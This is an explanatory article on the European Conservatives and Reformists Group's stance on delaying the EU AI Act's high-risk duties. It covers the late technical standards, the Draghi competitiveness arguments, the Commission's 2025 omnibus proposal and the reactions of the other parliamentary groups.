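# The ECR Group and the delay of the EU AI Act

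## The AI Act's deadlines and the ECR Group

The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) Group is a right-wing group in the European Parliament. It wanted the European Union to postpone the most demanding part of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. This part sets strict duties for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, border control and medicine. An amending law, in force since late July 2026, postponed those duties by sixteen months for some systems and a year for others. Most ECR members abstained when Parliament gave that law its final approval.

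### Risk tiers and the original timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text Parliament approved that March, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Companies must meet a long set of duties to sell high-risk AI systems. Some other systems carry a duty of openness. The maker of a chatbot, for instance, must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. Most software that uses AI, such as spam filters, falls into none of these tiers and carries hardly any new duties. General-purpose models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, have separate rules in their own chapter.

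The dispute over deadlines was about high-risk AI systems, of which there are two kinds. Stand-alone high-risk systems are those used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, exams, policing and border control. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. Product-embedded high-risk systems are part of a product that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a check by an outside body before sale. Software in a medical device that flags possible tumours on a scan would usually qualify.

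The Act calls the maker of the hiring software the provider, and gives it heavier duties than the employer who uses the product. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the product is in use, and must check its training data for gaps and biases that could, say, push women's applications down the list. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give employers instructions that explain what the system can and cannot do. A person must be able to oversee the ranking and overrule it, and the system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and corrects its products. Before it sells anything, it must complete a formal conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for hiring software, while the maker of the medical device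 needs the outside body.

Because so much of this takes preparation, the lawmakers staggered the start:

| Date | What was to begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, and most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for product-embedded high-risk systems |

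The first two dates passed as planned. The amending law moved the later two to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

People in Brussels call this kind of postponement "stopping the clock". The duties remain law, and only their starting date changes. Under the original Act, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 was exempt from the new duties unless its maker later changed the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities had a separate deadline in 2030. A later starting date gives firms more time to prepare, and it also lets more systems reach the market under the old rules.

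### The missing standards

The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, which gives providers very little guidance on which tests to run or what score is good enough. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. For the AI Act, the work fell to CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. In 2025 they told the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, that they were drafting standards on risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, along with a general framework for trustworthy AI and several more specific texts.

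Such a standard is valuable to a firm because, if a provider follows it, the authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, this presumption takes effect only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the law and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Some time can therefore pass between the standards bodies publishing a standard and firms being able to rely on it in this way.

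Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may use its own methods to show that it complies, but it must then defend them without the presumption of conformity, and a small company may not have the lawyers or engineers to do that. Missing standards therefore made compliance with the high-risk rules more expensive and less certain but not impossible, which affects how strong an argument the delay provides.

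The standards were late. The European Commission requested them in 2023, when the Act was still a bill, and later had to revise the request to match the final law. The standards bodies were due to finish by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April of that year that they expected to finish in 2026. When asked whether the delay would cause trouble for companies, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission might consider temporary alternatives to guide providers.

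By October 2025 the standards bodies had resorted to what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. A draft standard normally goes out for comment and a vote at the "enquiry" stage, then to a second, formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that a draft approved at enquiry could now skip the formal vote, with any comments held over for the next version. The quality management standard, one of the central ones, was then still weeks away from its enquiry. *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reported that several standards would still arrive only by April 2027 and that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they slipped further.

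Comparing these dates with the original timetable explains why firms complained. The original plan was to deliver the standards in August 2025 and start the stand-alone duties in August 2026. Firms wanted roughly that year to prepare because a standard on quality management or data changes how a company builds its product, so the company cannot leave compliance until the end. Engineers may have to collect new data and repeat tests, and someone has to write the documentation. The product then needs a conformity assessment, for which a maker of medical devices also needs an appointment with an outside body. A standard that arrives in April 2027 is eight months late for a duty that begins in August 2026. It also arrives less than a year before the new date of December 2027, so the postponement did not restore the original year of preparation for every standard.

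In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties for high-risk AI systems to the availability of standards and guidance, as *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the Parliament, explained (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026).

### The ECR Group

Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups, not by country, and the ECR is one of the larger groups. It had 81 members at the final vote on the amending law on 16 June 2026, and 75 of them took part, according to *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles the Parliament's roll-call votes. Others have joined since, including two Bulgarians. BTA's *Bulgarian MEPs Elena Yoncheva, Taner Kabilov Join European Conservatives and Reformists Group* (2026) reports that the Parliament's president announced their arrival on 8 July. The group now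 has 84 of the Parliament's 720 seats.

Two parties hold just over half of those 84 seats. Brothers of Italy, Giorgia Meloni's party, has 24 and Poland's Law and Justice has 20, and each supplies one of the group's two co-chairs, Nicola Procaccini and Patryk Jaki. About twenty smaller parties and a few independents share the rest. The French party Identity–Liberties has four seats, while the Sweden Democrats, the Czech Civic Democratic Party and the New Flemish Alliance of Belgium have three each. The parties are united mainly by their view of the EU. The ECR's manifesto for the 2024 elections, quoted in Eunews (2024), opposed a "European super-state" and any automatic deepening of political integration. Most of these parties want the Union to do less but do not want to leave it, and they tend to dislike long, detailed regulations that give the Commission new powers.

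Some of these parties have also been in government, so a government's position can easily be mistaken for the group's. In 2025, ECR parties led the governments of Italy, Belgium and, until December, Czechia. Those governments, often coalitions with parties from other families, sat in the Council and did not speak for the group in Parliament. In Poland, Law and Justice has been in opposition since December 2023, so a Polish minister who asked for a delay was not voicing an ECR position.

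In the European Parliament, the ECR sits between the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, and two groups further right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The ECR's member parties differ in how far right they are. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a pro-European think tank, counted the ECR among three groups of the radical and extreme right, but added that pro-European groups regard some of its members as acceptable partners. The EPP can therefore turn to the ECR when the centre will not agree, an option it mostly lacks with the other two groups.

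The EPP forms majorities with the groups to its right less often than the seat numbers might suggest. On 1 December 2026, the EPP had 185 seats, the Patriots 86, the ECR 84 and Europe of Sovereign Nations 27, according to Manuel Müller's *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)* (2026). Together they had 382 seats, and a majority of the whole house is 361. Without Europe of Sovereign Nations, the most extreme of the four, the others had only 355, although that can be enough when members are absent. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (Sieps), examined 5,282 roll calls between July 2024 and June 2026 and found that the EPP still worked mainly with the Socialists and the liberals of Renew Europe, and often with the Greens. But the option of a majority on the right strengthened the EPP's bargaining position, especially on environmental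 rules, migration and business policy, which includes bills to reduce the burden on companies.

Two members spoke for the ECR on the changes to the AI Act. Piotr Müller, of Law and Justice, followed the bill in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), and Assita Kanko, of the New Flemish Alliance and a vice-chair of the group, followed it in the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). When the two committees voted in March 2026, both members complained of burdensome rules in statements published in the group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. Their emphasis differed somewhat, in line with their committees. Müller asked for "realistic timelines" and more room for research and business, while Kanko spoke of a balance between fundamental rights and innovation.

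The ECR Group in the previous Parliament was divided over the AI Act. On 13 March 2024, 38 ECR members voted for it, 8 voted against and 13 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. No Italian or Polish member of any group voted against, so none of the 8 came from the two parties that now dominate the ECR. Parliament as a whole passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

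### How the EU amends a law

Once the AI Act was in force, changing even a date in it required another law. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose EU laws. It proposed this one on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The separate regulation on the AI Act became known as the AI omnibus.

A proposal then goes to the Parliament and the Council, which must agree on the same text. In Parliament, it usually goes first to one committee, but the AI omnibus went to two, IMCO and LIBE, working jointly. Each named a rapporteur to lead the work: Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, for IMCO and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, for LIBE. Groups without the lead appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them, and Piotr Müller had this role in IMCO. The committees amend the text and vote on a report,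 and then the full Parliament, the plenary, settles its negotiating position. Governments settle theirs in the Council. The Council adopted its position on the omnibus on 13 March 2026, and the committees adopted their report five days later (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission next meet in closed talks, known as a trilogue, to seek a single compromise text. Any compromise they reach is provisional until the plenary and the Council have each formally adopted it. Members can still table amendments at that stage, but a change would reopen the deal, so in practice they accept the whole package, reject it or abstain. A member who likes the new deadlines but dislikes the rest cannot vote for the deadlines alone.

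The old dates remain binding until the new law enters into force, even if politicians have promised to change them. Anyone in early 2025 who wanted to move the 2 August 2026 deadline therefore first had to persuade the Commission to propose a change, early enough for Parliament and the Council to pass it before that date.

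## Calls for a pause in 2025 and the argument from competitiveness

By the time anyone asked for a delay to the AI Act, the EU had a recent precedent. In late February 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which makes large companies publish data on their environmental and social impact, for companies that had not yet begun to report. It also proposed permanently exempting about 80 percent of the companies covered. The two proposals were linked, because a company has little reason to build a reporting system for a duty that lawmakers are about to lift. The AI Act later raised the same question of whether a delay would only give firms time to comply or also give lawmakers time to weaken the rules.

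Parliament debated the sustainability package on 10 March 2025. Tomas Tobé, for the EPP, wanted an urgent procedure for the delay. Six ECR members spoke, according to the official record, the European Parliament's *Cutting red tape and simplifying business in the EU* (2025), and most of them thought the Commission had been too timid. Tobiasz Bocheński of Law and Justice, speaking for the group, called the package a very small step in the right direction and wanted lawmakers to "cut, cut, cut and, once again, cut". Antonella Sberna, an Italian member, compared bureaucracy to an invisible tariff and put its cost to small and medium-sized Italian firms at €80 billion a year. Beatrice Timgren, from Sweden, wanted the EU to take a chainsaw to bureaucracy as Argentina had done. Kosma Złotowski and Sebastian Tynkkynen mostly blamed climate policy. Bert-Jan Ruissen, a Dutch member, welcomed the package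 as a necessary correction but asked how the Commission would fight child labour and slavery if companies no longer had to look beyond their direct business partners.

None of the six mentioned AI. It was Svenja Hahn, a German liberal from Renew Europe, who said that the next omnibus had to be digital. The ECR speeches show general support for deregulation, from which one could have guessed the group's later view of the AI Act, but they contain no position on the Act.

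### From the June Council to the autumn

The idea reached the AI Act on 6 June 2025, at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg. Dariusz Standerski, secretary of state for digital affairs in Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Five days later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that Standerski would make any postponement depend on whether the tools that help firms comply were finished.

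The Czech deputy minister of industry and trade, Jan Kavalírek, asked for a two-year postponement, but accounts differ on how much of the Act he wanted it to cover. According to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, he meant everything that did not yet apply, which would have included the rules for general-purpose models due that August. According to *AI Regulation*, from the German technology site heise, he meant only some of those parts. Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, wanted a moratorium on all new digital rules and a reform of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Spain's minister, Oscar López, opposed a pause and spoke instead of "synchronizing our clocks".

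Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told the ministers that they "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were not ready. According to Andrews, she also complained that the discussion itself had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the rules. Later in June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called for a pause.

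The Czech government, under Petr Fiala of the Civic Democratic Party, was the only one led by an ECR party among those that had asked for delay by then. Kristersson's party and that of Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, belong to the EPP. Fiala was also arguing against regulation more broadly. After a summit on 26 June, he counted "limiting excessive regulation" among the Czech priorities that EU leaders had adopted, according to the Czech Government's *Prime Minister Fiala after European Council Meeting* (2025).

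In the largest appeal from business, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked the Commission on 3 July for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*. The signatories included the heads of ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral. They wanted to postpone both the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply a month later, and the duties for high-risk AI systems. They wanted time for companies to comply, but also for "further simplification of the new rules", as quoted by Kroet (2025) in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. For these companies, at least, the delay was therefore partly a way to reopen the substance of the Act.

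The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters. He said the deadlines were set by a law that the Commission had to enforce. This was true, but the Commission could also propose to change that law. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a journalist pointed out that Virkkunen had just told Politico something different, that the Commission would decide on a delay the following month, once it knew where the standards stood. Regnier did not contradict her, and said only that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

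In September the Commission narrowed its refusal. Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* that Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told Parliament's LIBE committee on 22 September that "an overall moratorium" was not on the table. That wording left room to delay part of the Act, which was all that several governments wanted. Denmark had taken over the Council presidency in July, and on 10 October Olsen argued that firms could not comply without guidelines and standards. "It's our fault if we're not ready", she said. In *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, Stieffatre named Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as other supporters of a pause. Her list did not include Italy and Belgium, the other two countries with prime ministers from ECR parties, although she did not present it as complete.

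### What the ECR said before November

No formal demand by the ECR Group for a pause in the AI Act, or call for one by an individual ECR member, has come to light from before 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed a pause. One may exist in a written question or a little-noticed speech, so the group was not necessarily silent. But the calls that shaped the public debate that year came from others, many of them in governments that the ECR opposed or had no part in. The Czech request is the closest to an ECR position from these months, but it was the position of a coalition government in the Council.

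This makes it hard to credit the group with starting the campaign for delay. By the time the ECR argued that burdensome AI rules hold back European business, the argument was already familiar in Brussels, largely because of Mario Draghi.

### Draghi's report and Draghi's speech

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, addressed the subject twice, a year apart, and asked for different things each time.

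The first was Draghi's (2024) report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, which argued that Europe needed at least €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment every year. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024), Draghi reported that American companies received 61 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent. He attributed the American lead mainly to the size of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses, their close partnerships with firms such as OpenAI, and the supply of venture capital, according to heise's *Draghi competition report*.

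Draghi also sharply criticised regulation. In a passage that Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, he counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to avert harms that may never occur. His example from the AI Act was the extra requirements for general-purpose models above a computing-power threshold. Those requirements do not concern hiring software or medical devices. For AI regulation, he proposed simpler rules, more uniform application of the GDPR and an end to its overlaps with the AI Act.

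A year later, in a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025 (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*), Draghi (2025) called the AI Act a source of uncertainty. He said the bans had "landed without major complications" and that codes of practice and guidelines had made clear who was responsible for what. But he wanted to pause the next stage, the duties for high-risk AI systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

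Olsen and Standerski had tied a delay to missing standards and guidance, so it would end once these were ready. Draghi's condition has no such end point and seems hard to meet, because the drawbacks of a duty show up mostly when firms have to carry it out. Trials and impact studies could reveal some of them earlier. Draghi also wanted enforcement to be based on assessing models after the fact by their "demonstrated risks". The high-risk rules rely heavily on checks before sale, so this would mean changing how the Act works as well as when it applies.

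### Testing the argument from competitiveness

Neither Draghi nor the chief executives set out their case as a formal argument, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Europe is behind the United States and China in AI, and this holds back its growth.
2. Heavy regulation is one of the main causes.
3. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems will add to the burden once they apply.
4. Postponing those duties would help European firms more than it would harm the people whom the duties protect.

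It would follow that the EU should postpone them.

According to Draghi, American developers produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers 3. Europe is also slow to use AI. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, cited a Eurostat figure that 13.48 percent of European firms used it. He thought this mattered most in services, which make up 70 percent of the European economy and largely missed the productivity boom that computers brought to American services in the 1990s.

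The AI Act is much harder to blame for the gap. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026, so they bound no one in 2024, when American developers built those 40 models. Europe's weakness in digital technology is decades older than the Act. Draghi's best figure for the cost of regulation, that data costs EU firms about 20 percent more than their American peers, concerns the GDPR.

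A law can have effects before it applies. A start-up that expects heavy duties in two years may never raise the money to begin, because investors look ahead. Meyers noted that technology firms appeared to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. This is the best evidence for the companies' side, but it is thin. It doesn't show how large the effect was, and it concerns the Act in general, so the high-risk duties may have contributed little.

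The other explanations are better supported. Draghi's report pointed to a shortage of capital, and in his speech he said that industrial electricity cost on average more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and that power made up as much as 40 percent of a data centre's operating costs. Market size also matters, because a European start-up that wants to expand faces different company rules in each member state. Draghi therefore called for a "28th regime", a single set of rules that a firm could use across the whole Union. Meyers, citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, concluded that factors other than regulation seem to play a much bigger role in Europe's meagre growth. The 27 sets of company rules are also regulation, but they are an argument for common European rules, and a uniform AI law could in principle make it easier for a firm to sell in every member state.

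The claim that the high-risk duties would become a burden is easier to defend. Meyers expected only a small minority of uses to be high-risk, but he thought the duties could make it significantly harder for small firms to enter the market. He also called the Act's risk categories crude. For instance, all AI that evaluates learning outcomes counts as high-risk, even where it could do a lot of good. He thought the real burden came from the Act's substantive requirements, so cutting reports and paperwork would not relieve it.

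Some of that burden would fall on the kind of AI in which Europe has the best chance. European firms hold more than half of the world market for industrial automation, according to Draghi, yet only about 10 percent of manufacturers used AI in 2024. If software built into a machine or a medical device counts as high-risk, the duties could slow its adoption. Firms in this position have a much stronger complaint than developers of foundation models, which work under separate rules. Postponing the high-risk duties would do very little to close the gap of 40 models to 3.

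Whether a delay would help on balance depends on its purpose. Extra time to apply a finished standard would clearly help firms. This is a good argument for delay, whether or not Europe is behind in AI.

Delay also has drawbacks for business. Meyers stressed that investors in AI need stable and predictable rules, which an uncertain deadline does not give them. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German EPP member Axel Voss, had some sympathy with the companies, since Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Yet he told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans after "just a little bit of opposition". A delay can also lead to further delay. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, held a round table with regulators and member states in September and described a "vicious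 circle", in which governments that expect a pause put off appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. According to Stieffatre, some of the governments at the meeting supported suspending the high-risk duties, but only if the pause was "limited and targeted".

On 9 July, more than 50 civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen on behalf of the people whom the high-risk duties protect, opposing both a delay and a reopening of the Act. The signatories included Access Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and the European consumer organisation BEUC. They warned that either step would undermine key accountability mechanisms. They accepted that the EU could simplify its rules but wrote, in a passage quoted by Kroet, that simplification "should build on hard-won legal protections, not dismantle them". They also said there was no "credible evidence" that deregulation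 was necessary or would work.

The organisations were largely right about Europe's AI gap, since nobody in the debate had offered more than anecdotes to link it to the high-risk duties. Their objection is weaker against a short delay tied to the standards, because there was solid evidence that the standards were late. But even during a short delay, a job applicant whom a faulty program ranks last goes without the checks on training data and the human oversight that the Act promised. The chief executives also wanted to use the time for further changes, which gave the organisations good reason to suspect that a pause would bring more than a delay.

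### The Draghi remedies that the ECR rejects

The ECR Group agreed with Draghi that regulation was excessive, but disagreed with him about much else. In his September speech, Draghi asked the EU to consider "common debt for common projects", with member states borrowing together to pay for things like energy grids and research. He also wanted the EU to work more like a federation where it mattered most. The ECR had campaigned against that kind of integration in 2024.

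The ECR Group did not support either of two resolutions on Draghi's report that Parliament passed in 2025. The first, on how to finance the investments the report had called for, passed on 10 September, six days before the speech. No ECR member voted for it, 61 abstained and 11 voted against, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Investments and reforms for European competitiveness*. The second, on the institutional side of the report, passed on 25 November, six days after the Commission had proposed to delay the high-risk duties. All 73 ECR members who took part voted against it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Institutional aspects of the report on the future of European competitiveness*. It passed by 330 votes to 273, with 38 abstentions. The EPP was divided, with 46 of its members voting against.

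The ECR's opposition to joint borrowing is clearer from its press release than from the November vote. The vote alone does not prove it, because members could have voted against the text for other reasons. In the European Parliament's *Institutional aspects of the Report on the future of European Competitiveness* (2025), members asked for more majority voting, steps towards treaty change, new sources of revenue for the EU and joint investment. They mentioned the lessons of NextGenerationEU, the recovery fund that the EU financed by borrowing, but did not use the words "common debt". The press release, the ECR Group's *Bocheński*, lists common debt among the group's objections. Bocheński, who had followed the file for the group, said that Europe would not become more competitive "by stripping national governments of their democratic vetoes".

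A party can consistently accept Draghi's view of regulation and reject his view of debt. But Draghi saw regulation as one of several causes of Europe's weakness, so a party that cites him to support a pause in the AI Act still needs its own answer on capital and energy. Bocheński proposed cutting red tape, improving the single market and reversing the Green Deal, the EU's programme of climate laws. On energy, at least, this is close to the opposite of Draghi's advice. Draghi wanted more flexible climate targets for the car industry, but called decarbonisation the best long-term path to energy independence.

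## The Commission's proposal of November 2025 and the first reactions

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the delay that its spokesman had ruled out in July. Its reasons were that the standards were missing and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission wanted to set the new starting date for the high-risk duties later, once firms had the help they needed, with a final deadline in case that took too long.

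### How the new dates would have worked

The Commission would first have to confirm that enough "support tools" were available, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2025), slides it presented to national officials on 21 November. Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that such tools included standards, specifications and guidelines. Her speech is on the website of the Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party that republishes Parliament's debates.

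The duties would apply to stand-alone high-risk systems six months after the Commission's decision, and to product-embedded ones twelve months after it. Without a timely decision, they would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Suppose the Commission had confirmed on 1 May 2027 that the tools were ready. The maker of software that ranks job applicants would have had to comply from 1 November 2027, and the maker of software that flags tumours on a scan from 1 May 2028. Other decision dates give other results:

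| Commission confirms readiness | Duties for the hiring software | Duties for the medical software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 May 2027 | 1 November 2027 | 1 May 2028 |
| 1 October 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the autumn of 2025, several standards were not due until April 2027. If the Commission had waited for all of them, the duties for stand-alone systems could hardly have begun more than a month or two before the final deadline. They could have begun much earlier only if the Commission had declared firms ready without the full set of standards, perhaps relying on its own guidelines, but firms would then have lacked some of the detailed help that was the main reason for the delay. The test also covered only the support tools, so the Commission could have started the countdown while some countries still had no working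 authority.

The AI omnibus also contained permanent changes. The Commission and the member states, rather than companies, would become responsible for making sure that companies' staff understood AI. A provider whose system fell within a high-risk area but qualified for an exemption would no longer have to register it. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, would oversee applications, such as ChatGPT, that a company built on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers and users of any AI system could process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Some concessions for small firms would extend to slightly larger ones. The other regulation in the package would amend the GDPR, partly by redefining personal data and making it easier to use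 such data to develop AI.

These changes left the central duties for high-risk AI systems largely intact. But the first formal proposal for a delay already included changes to the rules, as the civil-society organisations had feared in July.

### The ECR Group's first response

The ECR Group gave its view in *Week Ahead 24*, its preview of the plenary session that opened on 24 November. The group acknowledged "some incremental improvements" but said the package "falls short of what is needed to help Europe keep pace". It asked for fewer overlapping obligations and for "transitional measures where necessary". A delay to the high-risk duties could count as a transitional measure, but the group did not mention that delay or any date in the AI Act.

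The same preview is much more precise about the EU's deforestation rules, which the Commission also wanted to postpone in part. The ECR Group demanded a 24-month delay of those rules for all companies and a new simplification bill early the next year. On AI, the group began by asking for lighter rules, which suggests that a delay was not its priority.

Parliament debated the package for about an hour on the evening of 25 November. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2025) lists the debate as item 16, "Digital Package", on the same day as the ECR's vote against the resolution on Draghi's report. According to the speeches republished by the Partei des Fortschritts, a Polish ECR member welcomed the proposal as a first step towards deregulation but said it was not enough. He argued that the legal risk of investing in AI in Europe drove companies and funds abroad. He promised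 amendments to make the bill more ambitious and hoped the EPP would support them. He did not mention the postponement either.

Twelve days earlier, in a debate on an EU summit, the same member had complained that nobody would invest in a place where business became less predictable every year. This is a reasonable argument against constant new regulation. It also applies to a starting date that the Commission could set at six months' notice, although he did not make that argument about the omnibus.

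### The other groups

Virkkunen said the delay was meant to ensure that the support tools were in place before the high-risk rules applied, and was "not about backing down from these rules".

The EPP was the most favourable of the large groups. On the day of the proposal, the EPP Group's *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025) called the package a critical boost for industrial competitiveness. In the plenary, a German EPP member asked mainly for coherence between the AI rules and the GDPR, saying "We don't want to break anything down", according to the transcript on the Partei des Fortschritts site. His remarks were much more cautious than the ECR's talk of deregulation.

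The Socialists (S&D) began their campaign before the Commission published its proposal. In a letter about a leaked draft, made public on 11 November, they warned that simplification must not weaken legal certainty, enforcement or fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms against European Commission's desire*. During the plenary debate, they objected to reopening recent laws without an impact assessment and suspected that American pressure was behind the plan, according to *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025* (2025) from the Advertising Information Group, which follows EU policy for the advertising industry.

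Renew Europe was divided. Irena Joveva, a Slovenian vice-president of the group, supported removing duplication between laws. But she accused the Commission of loosening safeguards and making it possible to feed people's personal data to AI systems, according to a summary from her office (Office of Irena Joveva, 2025). She thought this would benefit American technology companies without helping the European start-ups that had followed the rules.

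Sergey Lagodinsky, speaking for the Greens, called a stop-the-clock mechanism "understandable" but objected that "ending it at any moment makes planning impossible", in the version of his speech published by the Partei des Fortschritts. The Greens were much more hostile to the package as a whole. They, the S&D and The Left were already planning to reject the Commission's proposals, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

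If those three groups kept to that plan and Renew split, the EPP would need votes from its right. The Polish member's offer of help therefore had some value, even though the ECR wanted to go further than the EPP.

On 3 December the Commission presented the package to the IMCO committee, where the groups largely repeated their earlier positions. The Advertising Information Group reported that the EPP welcomed clearer and more workable obligations and that the S&D worried about how the law would classify risks and protect data. The ECR asked for deeper simplification and opposed an EU-level reporting mechanism.

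This was probably the "single-entry point", a portal that the EU's cybersecurity agency would run. A railway company hit by ransomware, for example, could report the attack there once instead of notifying several authorities. The European Commission estimated that the portal would save firms about €41.5 million a year. The ECR wanted fewer overlapping obligations, which might have made the portal attractive to it, but it also tends to distrust new central bodies. The portal belonged to the other regulation in the package, so this objection did not concern the AI Act's deadlines.

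### Delay on condition of further change

The Conservative, an outlet sympathetic to the ECR, published a fuller argument about the postponement in an opinion article on 22 November. *EU Has Postponed the AI Act* (2025) called the delay good news, but "only if we change direction". It argued that postponing without corrections would be one more symptom of European immobility. The article cited the ECR Group's views with approval and also called for a more ambitious reform, but it was not a statement by the group.

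The article proposed broad corrections, saying that Europe should put innovation before bureaucracy and invest in its own AI models, chips, cloud services and supercomputers. It also complained that small firms might be unable to afford compliance and that lawmakers had written rules before the technical standards existed. The second complaint is a good reason to wait for the standards, but it does not show that the rules are wrong. The article did not name any duty in the AI Act that lawmakers should remove or rewrite.

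It also listed dangers to individual freedom, including intrusive biometric surveillance, opaque algorithms in public decisions and automatic evaluation systems that nobody can inspect. The high-risk duties are meant to address many of these dangers, so a conservative who takes them seriously has a reason to want the duties sooner, or at least to say which other safeguards should apply in the meantime.

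The Commission gave some encouragement to those who hoped to use the delay for deeper changes. Virkkunen told Parliament that the package was "not the last step" and pointed to a "digital fitness check", a review of all the EU's digital rules that the Commission planned to complete in the first quarter of 2027. The results would arrive before the final deadline for stand-alone systems, leaving time to propose further amendments before most of the high-risk duties applied.

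### Objections to the delay

In their study for the IMCO committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė partly supported Lagodinsky's complaint about planning. They thought that tying the duties to readiness might suit the realities of implementation better, but could complicate planning if the test for readiness was not transparent and predictable. By contrast, AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Europe, welcomed the new timeline in its statement *Digital Omnibus* (2025) as one of several measures that would give firms "more certainty about how and when" they had to comply.

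"Impossible" was too strong, because a firm would always have known the last possible date and would have had at least six months' warning of an earlier one. But six months is half the preparation time that the original timetable allowed, and too little for a company that has to collect new training data. A firm could have prepared for an early start and gained less from the delay, or counted on December 2027 and risked having to comply in June 2027. This is a serious objection to the floating date, though not to postponement itself, and lawmakers later met it by writing fixed dates into the law.

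A more urgent difficulty was that the August 2026 deadline, less than nine months after the proposal, still stood until the amendment passed. The headline in The Conservative said the EU had postponed the Act, but the Commission had only proposed a delay. Advisers and industry figures warned of "regulatory chaos", according to a Politico report summarised by the Advertising Information Group. They feared that the old rules might apply briefly before the new ones replaced them. A provider of hiring software, for example, had to decide whether to pay for compliance by August or trust politicians to pass the amendment in time.

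According to Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, the Commission was still collecting public feedback until 20 January 2026, and its estimate that the two omnibus regulations would save at least €1 billion a year assumed adoption by early 2027. That would have been months too late for the August deadline. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that, at a LIBE committee hearing on 26 January, members were still questioning whether the proposals would bring legal certainty and how far American technology companies had influenced them.

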